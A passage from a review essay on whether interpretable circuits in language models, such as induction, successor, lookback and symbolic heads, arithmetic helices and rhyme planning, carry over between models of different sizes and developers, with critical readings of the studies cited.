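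The heads' position was much less regular. In the 14-million-parameter model, which has only six layers, the strongest head formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. Models of different sizes agreed little even on relative depth, though the scores tended somewhat to peak in the middle layers. So a researcher could predict when such a head would form in a new Pythia run, but would still have to search for where it formed. Trott measured where the heads attended, but did not test what they contributed to the model's predictions.

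All of these runs used the same training data. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compared three models with different designs and data: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion of them for any one token. Induction heads again formed within roughly the first 2% of training in each model. But the set of induction heads at that point overlapped the final set by only about a third. Many strong early heads lost the role, and others took it on late in training. Some of the heads that lost it became duplicate-token heads and still mattered to the task, so a list of only the induction heads left out part of the working circuit.

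Xu also followed attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. Their timing was irregular. In OLMo 1B, the share of heads that were sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints, while in the other two models it climbed gradually. In OLMo and OLMoE, sinks became common only after 10 to 20 times as many tokens as induction heads had needed. Their position was partly fixed. None of the three models had a sink in its first two layers at any checkpoint, and earlier researchers had seen the same in the mid-size Llama-2 7B. Which features of a head type carry over therefore depends on the type. Trott's result for previous-token heads does not extend to heads in general.

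### One label, two kinds of head

A head's function is hard to establish because heads in two models can behave alike on one set of sentences and differently on another. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) report such a case from their study of ambiguous words. The word "lamb" means meat in "She liked the marinated lamb" and an animal in "She liked the friendly lamb". A model that separates the meanings should give "lamb" rather different vectors in the two sentences.

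They measured the distance between such vectors for 504 pairs of sentences and checked how well it predicted people's ratings of how related the sentences were in meaning. Distances from Pythia-14M explained 15% of the variance in the ratings, those from Pythia-410M explained 52%, and those from the best model, with 6.9 billion parameters, explained 60%. The human benchmark was 64%.

Rivière and Trott then searched the 14M and 410M models for heads that attend from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, here from "lamb" to "marinated", and found some in both. The main candidates in the 14M model were two heads in layer 3, and the researchers altered the sentences to see what those heads were responding to.

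When the researchers wrote "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two heads attended mostly to "of", so it had only been attending to the previous token. The other still attended to "friendly". But when a verb or another noun determined the meaning, as in "He swung the bat" or "The pond was drained", mostly different heads responded, one set for verbs and another for nouns. The 410M model had heads that attended to the informative word in all of these cases.

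The heads in the smaller model are narrow and tied to adjectives next to nouns, but that description is wrong for the larger model. A researcher who tested both models only on the original sentences would have missed this difference and thought the heads equivalent.

Disabling the chosen heads also hurt the 14M model about 30 times as much as it hurt the 410M model. In the layer where the 410M model separated the meanings best, disabling the chosen heads did no more harm than disabling control heads. The larger model has 384 heads to the smaller one's 24, so other heads may perform the same function. The model may also rely mainly on heads other than the general-looking ones. Both models are small, and two sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

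### Successor heads

The middle view also depends on motifs recurring well beyond one model family. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes attention heads that move a token one step along a natural order, such as from "Monday" to "Tuesday" or from one number to the next. The researchers found these heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2. The heads that supported Greater-Than at different times in Pythia-160M are also successor heads.

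Gould and colleagues also studied how the heads represent what they increment. Across architectures and sizes, they found "mod 10" features, which respond to a number's remainder after division by 10, so 2, 12 and 22 share a feature. In Trott's terms, this goes beyond a match in function and comes close to a match in configuration, because the models share a way of encoding numbers as well as a behaviour.

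But a successor head is a single component, and the same heads also perform unrelated functions. A researcher who knows that a large model has one can search for it, but doesn't yet know which tasks use it or what it connects to.

### Addition as a test case

Researchers have worked out the complete method a toy model uses for addition and have then looked for it in language models. This tests whether something larger than a single attention head carries over.

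The toy version is modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They found that it places numbers around circles, like hours on a clock face, and adds by rotating. On one circle, the number a sits at the angle

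θ(a) = 2πka / 113

where k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. The model represents a and b by the sines and cosines of their angles and combines them with a standard identity:

cos(θ(a) + θ(b)) = cos θ(a) · cos θ(b) − sin θ(a) · sin θ(b)

A similar identity gives the sine. The score of each possible answer c is then a weighted sum, over a handful of circles with different values of k, of terms of the form

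cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right remainder. The k = 1 circle alone would barely separate neighbouring answers, since an answer that is off by one still scores cos(2π / 113), or 0.998. The other circles break this near-tie by placing neighbouring answers farther apart.

The method suits the task because a circle wraps around after 113 steps, just as the answers do. Ordinary addition doesn't wrap, so a language model could not use this method unchanged. The model also needs to track the size of the numbers.

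Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for circles in the way three mid-size models represent numbers. The models, GPT-J (6B), Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1 8B, added two numbers below 100. The researchers found that a helix describes the representation of a number well. The helix combines a straight line, along which numbers grow, with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

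For example, on the circle that repeats every 10 steps, each step is 36 degrees. To add 36 and 59, the 6 in 36 is at 216 degrees and the 9 in 59 is at 324 degrees. Together they make 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees. That is the position of 5, the last digit of 95. The other circles and the line narrow the answer down further.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also replaced the models' real activations with the fitted helix. The models kept much of their ability to add, so they appear to use this structure and not merely contain it. On their account, attention heads bring both numbers to the last position, MLP layers combine the two numbers' helices into a helix for the sum, and later MLP layers turn that into an answer. They showed the input and output of the combining step but did not establish how the MLP layers carry it out, so they did not show that the models apply the same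 trigonometric identity as the toy model.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined individual MLP neurons, mainly in Llama-3 8B, and concluded instead that the model does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". One neuron might respond when the answer falls in a certain range, and another when one of the numbers has a certain remainder. Each neuron raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, and the right answer gets the highest score because it fits the most patterns, without any single component computing the sum.

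The two accounts may be less opposed than their titles suggest. A neuron that reads the helix's straight line responds to a range of values, and one that reads one of its circles responds to a remainder. Someone inspecting one neuron at a time could therefore see a helix as a set of heuristic neurons. The remaining dispute is whether the neurons together carry out one tidy algorithm or just accumulate enough partial evidence.

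The third case is Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose size Anthropic has not published. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used an attribution graph to trace how the model adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the sum. The other works out the last digit, using features that act like entries in an addition table, including one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The model combines an estimate in the nineties with a last digit of 5 to get 95.

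| | One-layer toy model | Mid-size language models | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it represents | Position on several circles | Position on circles, plus size | Last digit, plus rough size |
| How it combines the numbers | Trigonometric identities | Unresolved: a helix for the sum, or many heuristic neurons | Features for pairs of digits, alongside an estimate |
| Where the circles or digits come from | The modulus, 113 | Mostly the decimal system | The decimal system |

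The language models share the toy model's general idea of representing a number partly by its position in a repeating cycle. The cycles differ because text uses decimal numbers. The language models also represent size separately, which the toy model does not, and as far as anyone has shown, they combine the parts differently. The toy result was still useful because it gave researchers a reason to look for circles, but anyone who assumed that the whole algorithm carried over would have missed much of what the larger models do.

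However, this is a harsh test of transfer. A one-layer network trained only on modular sums, not on language, might use a method that fails to carry over even if circuits from GPT-2 do. A comparison with GPT-2 small would be fairer, but nobody can run it because that model got none of the additions right when Mueller and colleagues tested it. The language models are also hard to compare with one another because each study used its own method of analysis. The digit table in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the helix in Llama-3.1 8B could be two mechanisms or two descriptions of similar ones.

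### Two code models compared

Wilam (2026) applied the same method to two mid-size models from different developers, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. The July 2026 paper, *What, Where, and How*, studied programming languages, whose fixed grammars provide a ready-made list of things to look for. Wilam used 58 constructs in Python, such as the "for" loop, and 57 in Rust.

For each construct, he wrote prompts that all contained it but varied in other ways, and recorded which MLP neurons were active in every one. He then wrote prompts in which the same keyword appeared without its grammatical role, for instance inside a comment or a variable name. Removing the neurons that those prompts also activated left the ones specific to the construct:

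concept fraction = neurons active only for the construct / all neurons active for the construct

In Qwen, the fraction averaged 0.31 for keywords such as "import" and "break" but 0.02 for Python's built-in functions. Wilam calls these sets of neurons circuits, but unlike the IOI circuit, they include no attention heads or connections.

Qwen and DeepSeek were fairly similar in which constructs had their own neurons. The rank correlation between their concept fractions was 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But in both languages, Qwen's fractions peaked around layers 17 to 19 of 28, while DeepSeek's peaked at layers 6 and 7 of 32. The sets of neurons also developed differently from layer to layer. For six constructs, including "import" and "break", Qwen had many active neurons as early as layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek had almost none until layers 10 to 12, after which the number rose steadily.

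Wilam concludes that the representations' content is universal but their organisation is not, which is close to the middle view. Both parts of this conclusion need qualification. With a correlation of 0.65, the ranking in one model accounts for less than half of the variation in the other. Part of the agreement may come from the languages, because a keyword that often appears in other roles will tend to score low in any model. Wilam himself considers this kind of ambiguity the main influence on the score.

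The disagreement may come partly from his using the same fixed threshold to count active neurons in both models, since activations may be larger in one model than in the other. DeepSeek's fractions peak in layers where hardly any neurons pass the threshold, at least for those six constructs, so the peak may be based on very few neurons. A different measure varied less across layers. Simple classifiers trained on Qwen's activations could tell the construct from the bare keyword with at least 97.6% accuracy at every layer.

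There is even less causal evidence. Wilam ablated neurons only in Qwen and only for Python. The expected effect was clear for four constructs and marginal for two, but did not appear for "break". Both models have about 7 billion parameters, so the study shows that models of the same size can be organised quite differently, but not what happens as models grow.

### Predicting a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's

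Having to find every circuit afresh would matter less if the search were easy and reliable, but for now it is neither in large models. Trott answers the objection that automated methods will soon make generalisation unnecessary by arguing that researchers would still need a theory to make sense of all the circuits they had found. Shao and colleagues tried to avoid the search by training a mapping between models. If such a mapping worked well, it would count against the middle view, because specific components would then correspond between models.

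Their method, Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment, learns a matrix that translates between the components of two models. For the 1-billion and 3-billion Llama-3 models it works like this:

1. An attribution method scores each of the smaller model's 528 components by its importance to a task. The scores form a vector s.
2. Multiplying s by a matrix W, with 528 rows and 700 columns, gives a predicted score for each of the larger model's 700 components.
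3. A squashing function turns each predicted score into a number m between 0 and 1.
4. The larger model runs with each component's output replaced by a mixture, m × (clean output) + (1 − m) × (corrupted output).
5. Training adjusts W so that the model's predictions stay close to those of the clean run. A penalty on the average m stops it from keeping every component.

The only test of the matrix W that directly measures transfer is to train it on five tasks and apply it to a sixth. If W is trained and tested on the same task, it can produce whatever scores fit the larger model, so a good result may not depend on the smaller model at all.

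The table gives the area under the faithfulness curve for the 3-billion-parameter model on each held-out task. The direct circuit comes from running the attribution method on the larger model. For the last column, Shao and colleagues shuffled the smaller model's scores among its components before applying W. The random baseline is again 0.25 on every task.

| Task | Direct circuit | Transferred circuit | Transferred, scores shuffled |
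|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Simple multiple choice | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Easy science questions | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Hard science questions | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

Circuits transferred from the smaller model average 0.44, and those found directly in the larger model average 0.38, but the comparison means little where the direct circuit is poor. The area score is 0.25 if a circuit recovers nothing with half of the components in place and everything with all of them. By that standard, the direct circuits for IOI, addition and subtraction are close to worthless.

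On IOI, the transferred circuit beats the direct circuit, but the direct circuit is barely better than random. The transferred circuit's own lead over random is small, and half of it remains when the scores are shuffled. The same attribution method scored 1.42 on IOI in GPT-2 medium and 1.30 in GPT-2 large, so the low score in Llama-3 probably means that the search failed, not that the model has no IOI circuit.

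Shao and colleagues suggest that attribution gives cleaner results in small models. That may be right, and some of the transfer is real. On multiple choice and subtraction, the transferred circuits score nearly twice the random baseline, and shuffling removes almost all of the gain. But the arithmetic tasks are closely related, and W was trained on subtraction before it was tested on addition, and vice versa. The same is true of the easy and hard science questions.

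The results for other pairs of models are weaker. These are averages over tasks:

| Models | Direct circuit | Transferred circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1 billion to 3 billion | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3, 1 billion to 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3, 3 billion to 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion to 1.5 billion | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion to 3 billion | 0.87 | 0.29 |
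| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion to 3 billion | 0.87 | 0.31 |

The averages follow the same pattern as the multiple-choice scores given earlier, except that they don't clearly show transfer weakening as the size gap grows. The 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 model predicted the 8-billion one better than the 3-billion one did.

The circuit that Shao and colleagues transferred between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium scored 0.25 on IOI, the same as random, even though Merullo and colleagues had found every class of head from the GPT-2 small circuit in GPT-2 medium. When Shao and colleagues trained W on IOI itself, where it could select any heads, the score was only 0.22. The training procedure evidently failed to find a good circuit even with that freedom, so the transfer result is no evidence for or against a correspondence between individual heads.

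When Shao and colleagues replaced the matrix with a small neural network, which is more flexible, the average for the 1-to-3-billion pair rose from 0.38 to 0.50 on training tasks but fell from 0.44 to 0.32 on held-out ones. The part of the correspondence that generalises across tasks seems fairly coarse. Learning the correspondence also requires many runs of the larger model, which is worthwhile only if researchers reuse the matrix for several tasks.

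### A claim of close overlap up to 70 billion parameters

One preprint, *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026), reports a far closer match between circuits in Llama models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. It defines overlap as the number of connections found in both circuits divided by the number found in either. The reported overlap is 82% for modular addition, 74% for factual questions and 67% for working out what a pronoun refers to. Figures like these would be strong evidence that circuits carry over in detail.

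They do not fit the preprint's own counts. For modular addition, Uddin and colleagues list 3,412 connections in the 7-billion model's circuit and 8,923 in the 70-billion model's. Even if every connection in the smaller circuit had its own partner in the larger one, the overlap could not exceed

3,412 / 8,923 = 38%

To reach 82%, the researchers would have to match many connections in the larger circuit to a single one in the smaller, but they describe no rule for doing so. They match features by how strongly their activations correlate, but don't report the correlation they required or the overlap expected by chance. Their circuits leave out attention heads, and their code is available only on request.

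Uddin and colleagues also report a circuit that preserves 97% of GPT-2 small's accuracy at adding modulo 113, but they don't say what that accuracy is. GPT-2 small cannot do ordinary addition, so it is unlikely to manage modular addition without special training, and they mention none. The 67% to 82% figures therefore should not count as evidence about large models unless someone reproduces them with a method that others can check.

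## The case that large models have mechanisms of their own

If a small model cannot do a task, it has no circuit for that task that could transfer to a larger model. GPT-2 small fails at even simple multiple-choice questions, so studying it could not have revealed the heads that pick out the letter of the right answer in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. People mostly want explanations of abilities that the smallest models lack, such as working out what a character in a story believes, applying a new rule after two examples, or writing a line of verse to end on a planned rhyme.

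The successful comparisons are also limited as evidence because they use only tasks that both models can do. They miss any mechanism that exists only in large models, however common it is.

But a gap in ability does not establish this view. The large model may do the new task by combining familiar motifs, which fits the middle view just as well. Or the ability may come from its training data, in which case a small model trained on the right data would have it too. For a mechanism to belong to large models in a strong sense, it should differ from the circuits in small models, and small models should lack it because of their size.

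### Tracking what a character believes

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave models short stories about two characters. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Nobody can see into either container. The right answer is "coffee" when the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when it is what she believes the bottle contains, because she did not see Bob fill it. In a second condition, the story also states who can observe whom. If Carla can observe Bob's actions, the right answer about the bottle becomes "beer".

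The table gives the share of right answers for some of the models. Those labelled "Instruct" have had further training in following instructions.

| Model | Characters unaware of each other | Story states who can see whom |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3 70B Instruct | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1 405B Instruct | 0.88 | 0.97 |
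| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3 27B Instruct | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| OLMo-2 32B Instruct | 0.81 | 0.68 |

Only the two largest Llama models and Qwen2.5 14B Instruct scored above 0.8 in both conditions. Prakash and colleagues analysed those three models and studied Llama-3 70B in the most detail.

They found that the model answers by means of what they call lookbacks. In a lookback, the model makes two copies of the same piece of information. It stores one copy, the address, beside something it may need later, the payload. It carries the other copy, the pointer, to the place where the need arises. An attention head there finds the address that matches the pointer and retrieves the payload. For the question about Carla's cup, the steps are:

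1. The model marks the order in which things appear. Bob, the bottle and beer each get a marker for "first", and Carla, the cup and coffee each get one for "second". Prakash and colleagues call these markers ordering IDs.
2. At the word "coffee", the model gathers copies of the markers for Carla and the cup, which form an address. The payload beside them is coffee's own marker, "second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their markers to the last position of the prompt, where they form a pointer.
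4. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", and an attention head brings back the payload, "second drink".
5. "Second drink" now acts as a new pointer. It matches the marker at "coffee", and this time attention brings back the word itself.

The model processes the story before it reaches the question, so if it stores markers beside each drink, it can answer whichever question comes.

The best evidence for the pointer comes from an activation patching experiment. Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. The question is the same, but the right answer is now "tea", the first drink. They copied the activations at the last position of this prompt into the run on the original story. The model should then output "tea" if those activations contained the word, and "beer" if they contained only a pointer to the first drink, because beer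 comes first in the original story. It output "beer" when they patched any layer from 34 to 52, and "tea" when they patched layers after 56. "Beer" is the wrong answer in both stories, so the result is hard to explain without a pointer. The experiment used 80 pairs of stories, all of which the model had answered correctly beforehand.

Another lookback handles statements about who can see whom. The model creates a marker at the sentence "Carla can observe Bob's actions" and copies it to the words that follow. Patching that sentence changed the answer up to layer 23, and patching the question changed it after layer 31. Between those layers, neither patch changed the answer alone, but both together did, as expected if an address and a pointer have to match. Prakash and colleagues are less sure what this lookback retrieves, but they suspect it is the marker of the character being watched.

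Lookbacks are more elaborate than anything in the IOI circuit, but they resemble one part of it. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads also pass on a position, which guides where later heads attend. Prakash and colleagues distinguish lookbacks from induction heads because, in a lookback, the model copies the same reference to both the place where the information is and the place where it is needed.

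The accuracies are also limited evidence that size matters. Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B have the same number of parameters, but Llama-3.1 scored at least twice as high in both conditions. Instruction training raised Qwen2.5 7B from 0.28 to 0.95 in the easier condition, and both Qwen2.5 Instruct models beat the much larger Gemma and OLMo models. Each prompt began with six rules, including one about when to answer "unknown", so some models may have tracked the story but failed to follow the rules. Prakash and colleagues did not test any model with fewer than 7 billion parameters.

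They repeated the main patching experiments on Qwen2.5 14B and Llama-3.1 405B and found the same steps in both. Working out the algorithm in the 14B model would therefore have given a researcher the right outline for a model nearly 30 times as large. This is better evidence for transfer into large models than any comparison of IOI circuits, although it concerns the algorithm and not individual heads. The details differed even within Llama-3 70B, which appeared to use the same markers on a second set of stories but stored them along different directions in the residual stream.

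### Applying a rule to new words

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a task that a model cannot solve by remembering which words go together. Each prompt contains two complete examples of a pattern and a third that stops before its last word:

lamp frog lamp
coin tree coin
door fish

Yang and colleagues tested whether Llama-3 70B could complete a pattern after seeing examples of it. Given "lamp frog lamp", "coin tree coin" and then "door fish", the answer is "door", because the pattern is ABA. If the examples were "lamp frog frog" and "coin tree tree", the pattern would be ABB and the answer would be "fish". The model got 95% of the prompts right with tokens picked at random from its vocabulary, and Yang and colleagues found that it solves the task in three stages.

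| Heads | Layers | What they do in this prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Early | At the second "coin", attend to the first "coin" and record that this word is an A |
| Symbolic induction | Middle | At the end of the prompt, attend to the last words of the two complete examples and predict another A |
| Retrieval | Late | At the end of the prompt, attend to "door", the A of the unfinished example, and copy it |

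Many attention heads copy information about the word they attend to. Yang and colleagues propose that a symbol abstraction head copies only that word's position within its example. In "coin tree coin", the head matches the second "coin" to the word in first position, and a third word that repeats the first must be an A. The head's output is therefore much the same for "lamp frog lamp".

To find such heads, they had to separate the role of a word from the word itself. They paired an ABA prompt with an ABB prompt in which each pair of words had changed places, so that "lamp frog lamp" became "frog lamp lamp" and "door fish" became "fish door". The third word of each example is the same in both prompts, and so is the right answer, "door". They then copied the outputs of heads from the ABB prompt into the run on the ABA prompt. If a head carries only the word, copying its output should change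 nothing. If it carries the role, the model should apply ABB to "door fish" and answer "fish". They scored each head by the resulting change in logit difference:

score = (logit of "fish" − logit of "door") after patching − (the same difference) before patching

High scores were concentrated in a fairly small set of heads, in early layers at the third word of each example and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. A separate test that swapped the words but kept the rule identified the retrieval heads in later layers. The attention patterns largely matched the account and were sharper at the second example than at the first.

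Two of the three stages resemble mechanisms in small models. Symbolic induction heads continue a sequence as induction heads do, but they work on roles instead of words, and Yang and colleagues found that they are separate from the ordinary induction heads. Retrieval heads resemble the name-movers in GPT-2 small, which also copy a word that earlier heads have selected. The symbol abstraction heads have no obvious counterpart in the IOI circuit. Finding a mechanism in a 70-billion-parameter model does not show that a model needs that size to have it.

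### Planning the end of a line

Researchers have studied the effect of size most directly for planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) starts from a result that Lindsey and colleagues obtained with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Claude used a feature for "rabbit" that shaped the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, rather than writing word by word and choosing a rhyme only at the end. A feature is a pattern of activity, picked out by an auxiliary model, that ideally responds to a single concept. When Lindsey and colleagues altered the features for the planned word, Claude changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

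Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if its representation of a word causes it both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to write words that prepare for it (backward planning). Predicting a later word from the model's activations is not enough to show planning, because a researcher could do the same with a model that counts "0, 2, 4, 6", and counting requires no plan.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for both in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. In the simplest test, the model had to choose between "a" and "an". "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", and a model can choose "an" reliably only if it already represents the noun. The correct article was "a" for 353 of the 458 items, so a model that always answered "a" would be right 77% of the time. They therefore scored the two articles separately.

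| Qwen-3 models | Use of "an" where needed | Features for the planned noun |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never | Very few active |
| 4 and 8 billion | Sometimes, increasing with size | Many when the model is right, far fewer when it is wrong |
| 14 billion | More than 80% of the time | Many in both cases |

Setting the noun's features to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five on items that a model had got wrong made "an" much more likely, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. These mid-size models evidently have some of the connections from noun to article, but often fail to activate the noun's features strongly enough. The same changes hardly affected items that called for "a", presumably because the models choose "a" by default.

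In a second test, the models had to continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the correct continuation is "is 1". The smaller models tended to write "are 1 dog". When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the right verb, every model gave the right number. Even the smallest model could therefore do the subtraction, but it did not use the result in time to choose the verb. This is the clearest evidence that small models can lack a mechanism even when they have the knowledge it would use.

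Rhymed verse gave a different result. When Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete 985 couplets, Qwen-3 14B found a proper rhyme about 60% of the time, but with little planning. Near the end of the second line, features that respond to the approaching end of a line make the model attend back to the end of the first line, where it picks up the sound it has to match. It then produces a word with that sound.

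To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for another. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which counts as forward planning. Hanna and Ameisen then tested for backward planning, in which a model writes the rest of the second line to lead up to the new rhyme. They removed the last word from the new and original second lines and had the models complete each under the same steering. Backward planning should make the new rhyme easier to find after the new line, but the models did about equally well after both, so there was little sign of it.

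The 14-billion-parameter model sometimes planned a short phrase. For example, a feature for "night" was active before it wrote "in the night". But when Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features in ordinary prose, only about 10% of the model's outputs contained the corresponding word, made sense and had adapted the preceding words to fit.

The couplets support this view better than a task that only the large model can do, because Qwen-3 14B and Claude 3.5 Haiku can both write rhymes. A researcher who had worked out the circuit in Qwen would wrongly expect Claude to look for its rhyme near the end of the line. Size may not explain this difference, because the models come from different developers and Claude's size is unknown.

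Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard for a model to learn, so a model learns it only after exhausting simpler ways to improve its predictions. On this account, a model may learn to plan for "an" but have no capacity left to learn to plan a line of verse. They also mention a cause unrelated to size. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word of a text that someone else wrote. If it fails to anticipate "an", the next word it sees is still "an", so it never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs could create more pressure to plan.

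Other results from Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that training matters. Qwen-3 14B planned for English articles but did much worse with the Spanish articles "el" and "la", where it had few planning features. They think this may be because the model is weak in Spanish. On the test with "is" and "are", only models with instruction training came to use "is" reliably. Models of the same sizes without it could do the subtraction but still chose the wrong verb.

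They also point out that a fairly small model was enough in one case. For questions that require several steps of recall, earlier work had found circuits in Gemma-2 2B that look similar to those in Claude.

### A workspace that simple tasks may bypass

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study of Claude, suggests another reason the classic test cases could be misleading. It draws on a neuroscience theory that only a small part of the brain's activity is available for deliberate thought and speech. Anthropic's summary describes a set of representations in Claude, called the J-space, that plays a similar role. Once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost what Anthropic calls its "higher-order cognitive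 functions".

According to the summary, Claude does not use the J-space to write fluently, recall simple facts or apply grammar. Researchers have mostly studied circuits in small models on tasks like these, including factual recall and subject-verb agreement. If the account is right, an analyst could describe all of those circuits correctly and learn nothing about this workspace. That limitation would come from the tasks, so it would apply equally to large and small models. We cannot tell from Claude's workspace alone whether smaller models have one.

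### What training data can do at a fixed size

The most direct way to test this view is to train a small model on the right data and see whether the mechanism appears. Li and Webb (2026) did this for the ABA and ABB patterns in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* They trained models with the GPT-2 small architecture from scratch, on prompts with one complete example and one unfinished one. The models had 86 to 94 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as Llama-3 70B.

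These models developed symbol abstraction heads. Li and Webb found three in an early layer, using much the same tests as Yang and colleagues used on the large model. The heads attended from the third word of the example to the word it repeated, and their outputs depended on the rule, not the particular words.

The small models then finished the task differently, without symbolic induction or retrieval heads. At the last position, they stored the A word and the B word of the unfinished example along separate directions in the residual stream, and their final layers took the answer only from the B direction. Under ABB, the right word was already there. Under ABA, the middle layers rotated the representation by 90 degrees in the plane of these two directions, which put the A word there instead.

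Li and Webb infer this rotation from how the activations move from layer to layer. They also trained simple classifiers on one rule and tested them on the other. The classifiers identified a word's role in layers 0 to 4 and the right answer in layers 7 to 11. This is less direct evidence than the patching that identified the heads.

Li and Webb next asked which features of the training data mattered. At the third word of an ABA example, they subtracted the average ABA activation and added the average ABB one:

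new activation = old activation − average for ABA + average for ABB

The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model then gives the answer the other rule requires. A high flip rate means the model represents the rule independently of the words.

| What they varied | Less diverse training data | More diverse training data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
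| Size of vocabulary | 100 tokens: 5% | 500 tokens or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Share of tokens that appear in only one role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

The row for training examples is the least informative, because models trained on very few examples never learned to do new prompts. The models in the last row had the same size and design and were about equally accurate on prompts like those in training, but only some had the symbolic mechanism. When every token had a fixed role, a model could solve the task by remembering which tokens were As and which were Bs. Some of the models that did this failed when Li and Webb swapped the roles. Length of training also mattered, because models with vocabularies of 50 or 100 tokens first solved the task without the mechanism and developed it only much later.

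They found a similar pattern on a task closer to belief tracking. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the model should answer "tall", so it must link each name to the word after it. The small models learned to give a name and its attribute a shared abstract marker, much as Llama-3 70B marks Carla, her cup and her coffee. Less diverse data again weakened this mechanism.

Even a 17-million-parameter network with no attention heads reached a flip rate of 100% on the ABA and ABB task. Li and Webb conclude that the mechanism depends on data, not architecture. But the result also suggests that the flip rate is a lenient test, on which two networks could both score highly while using different circuits. With only two rules, a model that represents the role of the third word also represents which rule applies, and a network could store that one fact in many ways.

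These models also had an advantage over general language models because they trained on a single task and could devote all their parameters to it. A small model trained on ordinary text has to learn grammar, facts and much else, and may never benefit enough from abstract rules to learn them. Li and Webb have shown that 90 million parameters are enough for symbol abstraction heads, but not that a language model of that size would develop them. They think the other two head types may require more varied rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies, but they have not yet tested this.

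### Absent in the small models tested, or impossible in small models

To show that small models cannot have a mechanism, researchers would need either a proof that the computation requires more layers or a wider residual stream, or repeated failures to train the mechanism into small models on suitable data. They have neither for lookbacks, symbolic heads or planning. The two smallest Qwen-3 models lack planning features for "an", but this evidence comes from only two models by one developer.

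Small models seem to have enough layers for lookbacks. The steps in the story about Carla need roughly four or five rounds of attention, one after another. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and its IOI circuit already chains four rounds, from previous-token heads to name-movers. But a small model trained on general text may still lack the capacity to learn such a mechanism alongside everything else.

If GPT-2 and Pythia lack a mechanism found in a large model, there is no circuit to carry over to the large model, whether the mechanism is impossible in those smaller models or merely absent. The difference matters more to a researcher who wants to train a small model as a stand-in for a large one. Li and Webb show that training a small model can produce the missing ability, and even one of the head types that Llama-3 70B uses for it. But the rest of the small model's circuit would have led the researcher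 to look for a rotation in Llama-3 70B, where Yang and colleagues instead found symbolic induction and retrieval heads.

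## Whether circuit analysis works on models with tens of billions of parameters

Researchers found lookbacks and symbolic heads in Llama-3 70B by patching activations, much as Wang and colleagues had done in a model about 600 times smaller. This shows that the methods can be used on large models, but not that the resulting explanations still hold when the prompts change. A list of important heads applies only to the prompts used to find them. To predict the model's behavior on other prompts, a researcher also has to know what information those heads carry.

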